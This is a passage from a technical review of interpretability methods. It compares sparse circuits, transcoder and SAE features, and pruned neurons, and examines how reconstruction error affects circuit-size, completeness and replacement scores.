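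Some of this advantage may come from how Gao and colleagues count edges. They measure circuit size mainly in edges, but their search removes nodes, and any nonzero weight between two remaining nodes counts as an edge. In a dense model, ten neurons that take input from ten coordinates have about 100 edges, even if only a few of those weights matter. Pruning the unimportant weights could make the dense circuits smaller, and Gao and colleagues agree that pruning edges directly would be better.

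Some of the sparse circuits are small enough to draw in full. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP block detect a quotation mark and its type, and one attention head in a later layer copies the type to the end of the string. These two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges in the whole model. Most of those edges play no part in this task, but there are few enough to check by hand.

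Other circuits are less tidy. A simplified circuit for deciding whether to close one list or two has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its main units have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the neurons and attention channels it omits have another 1,217.

In a model with a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improves both. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they do not expect models of this kind to match the most capable dense ones.

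## What the unexplained error does to the comparison

A dictionary that explains almost nothing can produce a very small graph. Suppose a set of transcoders has only one feature, and the rest of every MLP block's output goes into the reconstruction error. The graph for a prompt then contains that feature, the tokens, the logits, and one error node for each layer and token position. No path has more than two steps. Attribution looks highly concentrated by node count and path length, even though the error nodes contain nearly all of the MLP blocks' output.

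Real dictionaries do much better, but their graphs still mix units of two granularities. An error node counts as one unit even though it holds a whole vector. In a transcoder graph it also has no inputs, so tracing stops there. A full set of neurons needs no error nodes, so any comparison between features and neurons depends on how one counts the error.

### Three ways to count the error

Suppose twenty features each contribute 4 percent of a prediction, and one error node contributes the remaining 20 percent. An analyst can count the error as a single node, leave it out, or treat it as many units that the dictionary failed to separate. The table includes two versions of the last option.

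| Treatment of the error | n90 | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One node | 19 | 13.9 |
| Left out | 18 | 20 |
| Five units, each as large as a feature | 23 | 25 |
| 768 equal units | 404 | 31 |

Leaving out the error shrinks the total against which the features are measured. The 18 features account for 90 percent of what all the features contribute, but only 72 percent of the whole prediction. If 60 neurons shared the same prediction equally, it would take 54 of them to reach 90 percent, three times the number of features. But the fairer comparison is at 72 percent, which would take only 44 neurons.

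Treating the error as many units requires guessing how many. Five is the right number if the unexplained part divides like the explained part. Using 768, the width of the residual stream in the smallest GPT-2, means assuming that the error spreads evenly over coordinates whose axes are arbitrary. The features look more concentrated than the sixty neurons if the error counts as five units, and far less concentrated if it counts as 768.

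The problem is smaller when the error accounts for less than 10 percent of the credit, because the features alone can then reach 90 percent of the total, including the error. The number of features needed to reach it is an upper limit on n90, no matter how the error is divided.

A dictionary's reconstruction error does not directly give the error's share of the credit. Credit grows with the length of the error vector, and it also depends on whether that vector points in a direction that later layers use. The reported errors compare squared lengths, so their square roots give the relative lengths. Ameisen and colleagues measured a normalized error of about 11.5 percent in the largest cross-layer transcoder for their 18-layer model, which makes the error vector about 34 percent as long as the vector being reconstructed. By the same conversion, the SAE errors of 1 to 15 percent in Pythia-70M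 are 10 to 39 percent as long as the original vectors.

### Circuits with and without error nodes

Marks and colleagues let their subject-verb circuits include error nodes as well as features. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair, so they also tested circuits with all the error nodes removed and with only the attention and MLP error nodes removed.

Removing the errors of the residual-stream SAEs severely disrupted the model and lowered the maximum faithfulness any circuit could reach. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less damage, as one would expect from the model's structure. An attention or MLP error affects what one block adds to the stream, while a residual-stream error affects the running sum of everything computed so far. Removing the residual-stream error at every layer therefore discards information that the rest of the model needs.

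The result that fewer than 100 nodes preserve most of the behavior therefore depends on error nodes, at least those in the residual stream. The opposite test gives better evidence that the features matter. When Marks and colleagues ablated a few features and left every error in place, the model lost its preference for the right verb. The errors cannot produce the behavior alone, so those few features are necessary, although they may not be sufficient.

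Arora and colleagues followed the same practice in Llama 3.1 8B. They let an error node, here a vector of 4,096 numbers, enter an SAE circuit if its attribution score was above the threshold. This gives the SAE circuits an advantage, so the finding that neurons matched them is, if anything, conservative.

Li and Subramani instead held the SAE errors fixed while they ablated a small set of features. The fixed errors still carry information about the prompt, so they can preserve part of the behavior and make the removed features look less important. When researchers instead keep a small set of features and remove the rest, fixed errors improve the set's measured performance.

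### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from errors. The first, the graph completeness score, is an average over the nodes that receive inputs:

graph completeness = Σₜ wₜ (1 − eₜ) / Σₜ wₜ

Here eₜ is the share of node t's input that comes from error nodes, and wₜ is the influence of node t on the logits. (This score is unrelated to circuit completeness, where 0 is perfect.)

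The second, the replacement score, is the share of influence on the logits that starts at token embeddings rather than error nodes. Every path to a logit starts at one or the other. A path that starts at an error node adds nothing to the replacement score, even if it passes through five well-explained features, whereas the completeness score gives partial credit for the explained steps.

The completeness and replacement scores can differ greatly. If errors supply 20 percent of the input at every step, completeness is 0.8 however long the paths are, while the replacement score falls from 0.8 for paths of one step to 0.64 for two steps and 0.41 for four.

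For example graphs of the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues list these scores:

| Transcoder, 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The average node is explained almost equally well in both graphs, but much less of the influence in the per-layer graph traces back to the prompt.

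Path length may account for most of that gap. Raising completeness to the power of the mean path length on the capital-city prompt gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 for the cross-layer graph and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 for the per-layer graph, close to the listed replacement scores. If the per-layer paths were also 2.3 steps long, the estimate would be 0.56 instead of 0.40. This calculation is rough because it combines figures from two prompts and treats every path and step as average.

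A more exact relation leads to the same conclusion. Tracing back from the logit can end at an error node only once, so the chance of ending there is the mean number of steps multiplied by the average chance of reaching an error at each step:

1 − replacement = S × (1 − completeness)

where S is the mean length of all paths, including those that start at error nodes. This holds if completeness averages over the features and the logits, with each logit weighted by its probability. The listed scores then imply that S is about 2.0 for the cross-layer graph and 2.9 for the per-layer graph. The per-layer graph loses 1.6 times as much influence to errors. The larger error at each step contributes a factor of 1.1, and the greater number of steps contributes a factor of about 1.5.

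A low replacement score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary's features are poor. The choice of prompts also affects the score. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports both scores for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, and both rose with conversation length. The paper suggests that longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or that token embeddings may account for a smaller share of the influence, but it tests neither idea.

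Some software uses the same names for different quantities. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the scores on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, count only features that a user has grouped. An ungrouped feature lowers the score just as an error node does, so the score depends on how much of the graph the user has grouped as well as on the dictionary.

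### Why long paths disappear

Errors also affect the mean path lengths of 2.3 and 3.7, because these averages include only paths that start at token embeddings. A longer path has more steps at which an error can cut it off.

Suppose that without errors, half of the influence would travel over two-step paths and half over six-step paths, for a mean of four steps. If each step loses 20 percent of the remaining influence to errors, 64 percent of the influence on the short paths survives, but only 26 percent on the long ones. The surviving influence travels a mean of 3.2 steps. A worse dictionary would shorten the mean further, so its graphs would look simpler.

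Ameisen and colleagues call a related problem chain-breaking. In a long path, such as the seven-step path of Copenhagen features, one missing feature can prevent tracing any further back. At the per-layer completeness of 0.78, only about 18 percent of the influence would remain after seven steps. Cross-layer transcoders reduce this risk by merging the repeated features.

Errors also shift credit away from the early parts of a path. In the earlier example of a single chain of six features, n90 is 7 without errors. If errors supply 20 percent of the input at each step, the last feature has an influence of 0.8, the first has 0.26, and the embedding has 0.21. n90 then rises to 10 if we count the seven new error nodes and falls to 6 if we leave them out, so error nodes can make a graph look either less or more concentrated than the computation behind it.

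Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated replacement scores for public transcoders on short prompts that the models completed correctly. The table gives the median for eight of them.

| Model | Transcoder | Layers in model | Median replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Per-layer | 26 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Per-layer | 34 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Per-layer | 48 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Per-layer | 62 | 0.49 |
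| Qwen 3 8B | Per-layer | 36 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3 14B | Per-layer | 40 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Cross-layer | 26 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Cross-layer | 16 | 0.66 |

The dictionaries for the four Gemma 3 models have the same number of features per layer and a similar number active per token, but the score falls as the models get deeper. Longer paths would have this effect. The larger models also have wider residual streams and more neurons, which the same number of features has to explain, so the error at each step may grow too. The two cross-layer transcoders have the highest scores even though they have fewer than ten features active per token in the layer that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured. This fits the path-length explanation, though both transcoders are for small models.

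In the typical graph for Gemma 3 27B, about half of the influence starts at error nodes. If its graphs needed fewer features than those of Gemma 3 1B, the larger model's computation would not necessarily be more concentrated, because more of it might just be in the errors.

### Pruned neurons have errors too

A graph that keeps every neuron has a replacement score of 1, but it is very large, so researchers often keep only the most active neurons and treat the output of the rest as error.

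Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder features with pruned neurons on 30 prompts, with the same number of features or neurons active per token. Between about 10 and 100 active units, transcoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models, had higher replacement scores than the neurons, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active per token did not. Researchers can therefore trace more of the influence back to the prompt with features from some transcoders than with an equal number of neurons.

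If researchers keep 64 of the 10,240 neurons in an MLP block of Gemma 3 4B, the error is the sum of 10,176 known terms. With more computation, they can add neurons back until the error is small enough, or count exactly how many of the dropped neurons matter. A transcoder's error has no such list of terms, so treating it as many units requires a guess.

### Reconstruction and output match

A set of units can reconstruct an activation accurately without preserving the model's predictions, and vice versa. Suppose an MLP block's output is (10, 1), and later layers use only the second number. Reconstructing it as (10, 0) gives a squared error of about 1 percent of the output's squared length but removes the number later layers use, while reconstructing it as (5, 1) gives an error of about 25 percent and leaves the predictions unchanged.

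Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons and transcoders differ in this way. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP block, then measured the share of the output's variance that was missing and how far the resulting predictions were from the original model's (the KL divergence). At first, pruned neurons in Gemma 3 4B did badly on both measures. The missing variance was above 100 percent, which is worse than always predicting the average output.

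They then trained a linear map, W, and a constant, b, to correct the pruned output in each layer. The result is still a sum over the same neurons:

corrected output = W × Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ + b = Σᵢ aᵢ(W vᵢ) + b

Each neuron keeps its activation but gets a new output vector, so the correction adds no units that depend on the prompt. With this change, the neurons matched the original model's predictions better than the transcoders did, but the neurons' reconstruction was still much worse. The same pattern appeared in the other models tested.

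Adding a second linear map, from the block's input directly to its output, improved the reconstruction but not the predictions. The map would also complicate a count of units, because attribution could pass through it to earlier layers without going through any neuron in the block. A graph could then appear to need fewer neurons because the map computes part of the output that they would otherwise compute.

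Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behavior. This is plausible, but the test favors neurons. They trained the correction partly to reduce the KL divergence, the measure on which the neurons then did better, and they do not report giving the transcoders a similar correction. The result shows that a small set of active neurons can preserve predictions well once a correction has been trained, but not that the same neurons do so in the unmodified model.

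Despite its name, the replacement score is closer to a measure of reconstruction, and Shabalin and Piotrowski classify it that way. Transcoders can therefore have higher replacement scores than neurons but match the model's predictions less well.

Transcoder errors do affect predictions, however. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP blocks of their 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, without adding the errors back, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50 percent of prompts. The test was fairly hard, because they chose prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence. Errors also build up, since each layer works on input that earlier errors have changed. Still, for a prompt where the most likely token changed, an attribution graph would explain a prediction that the features do not make by themselves.

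### What the errors contain

The circuits that Marks and colleagues found suggest that at least some of the error is not random noise. If it were all noise, counting it as many meaningful units would be a mistake. Some error nodes scored high enough on the paired sentences to enter the circuits, so those errors must contain information related to grammatical number. Marks and colleagues also noticed that errors generally accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits from better SAEs, as one would expect if better SAEs capture some of that information in features.

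Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of an SAE's error. They suggest that this half contains features the SAE has not learned, while the SAE itself introduces most of the rest. If they are right, a better SAE could turn part of the error into additional nodes, but the remainder does not correspond to any missing units. An error node with 20 percent of the credit would then represent fewer missing units than its size suggests.

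Some errors may also come from features that several layers build up together, because an early layer's dictionary may have no direction for the unfinished version. This is harder to fix with a wider dictionary, because the missing unit belongs to several layers.

Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of the error in their graphs to dictionaries that are too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents. Unusual text makes the problem worse. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a request for a program that steals passwords, even though the request's spelling and capitalization are scrambled. Features related to refusal are active just before the model's answer, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph cannot show what activated the refusal features. Counting only features would make the model's processing of those words look very concentrated,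 but only because the dictionary explains almost none of it.
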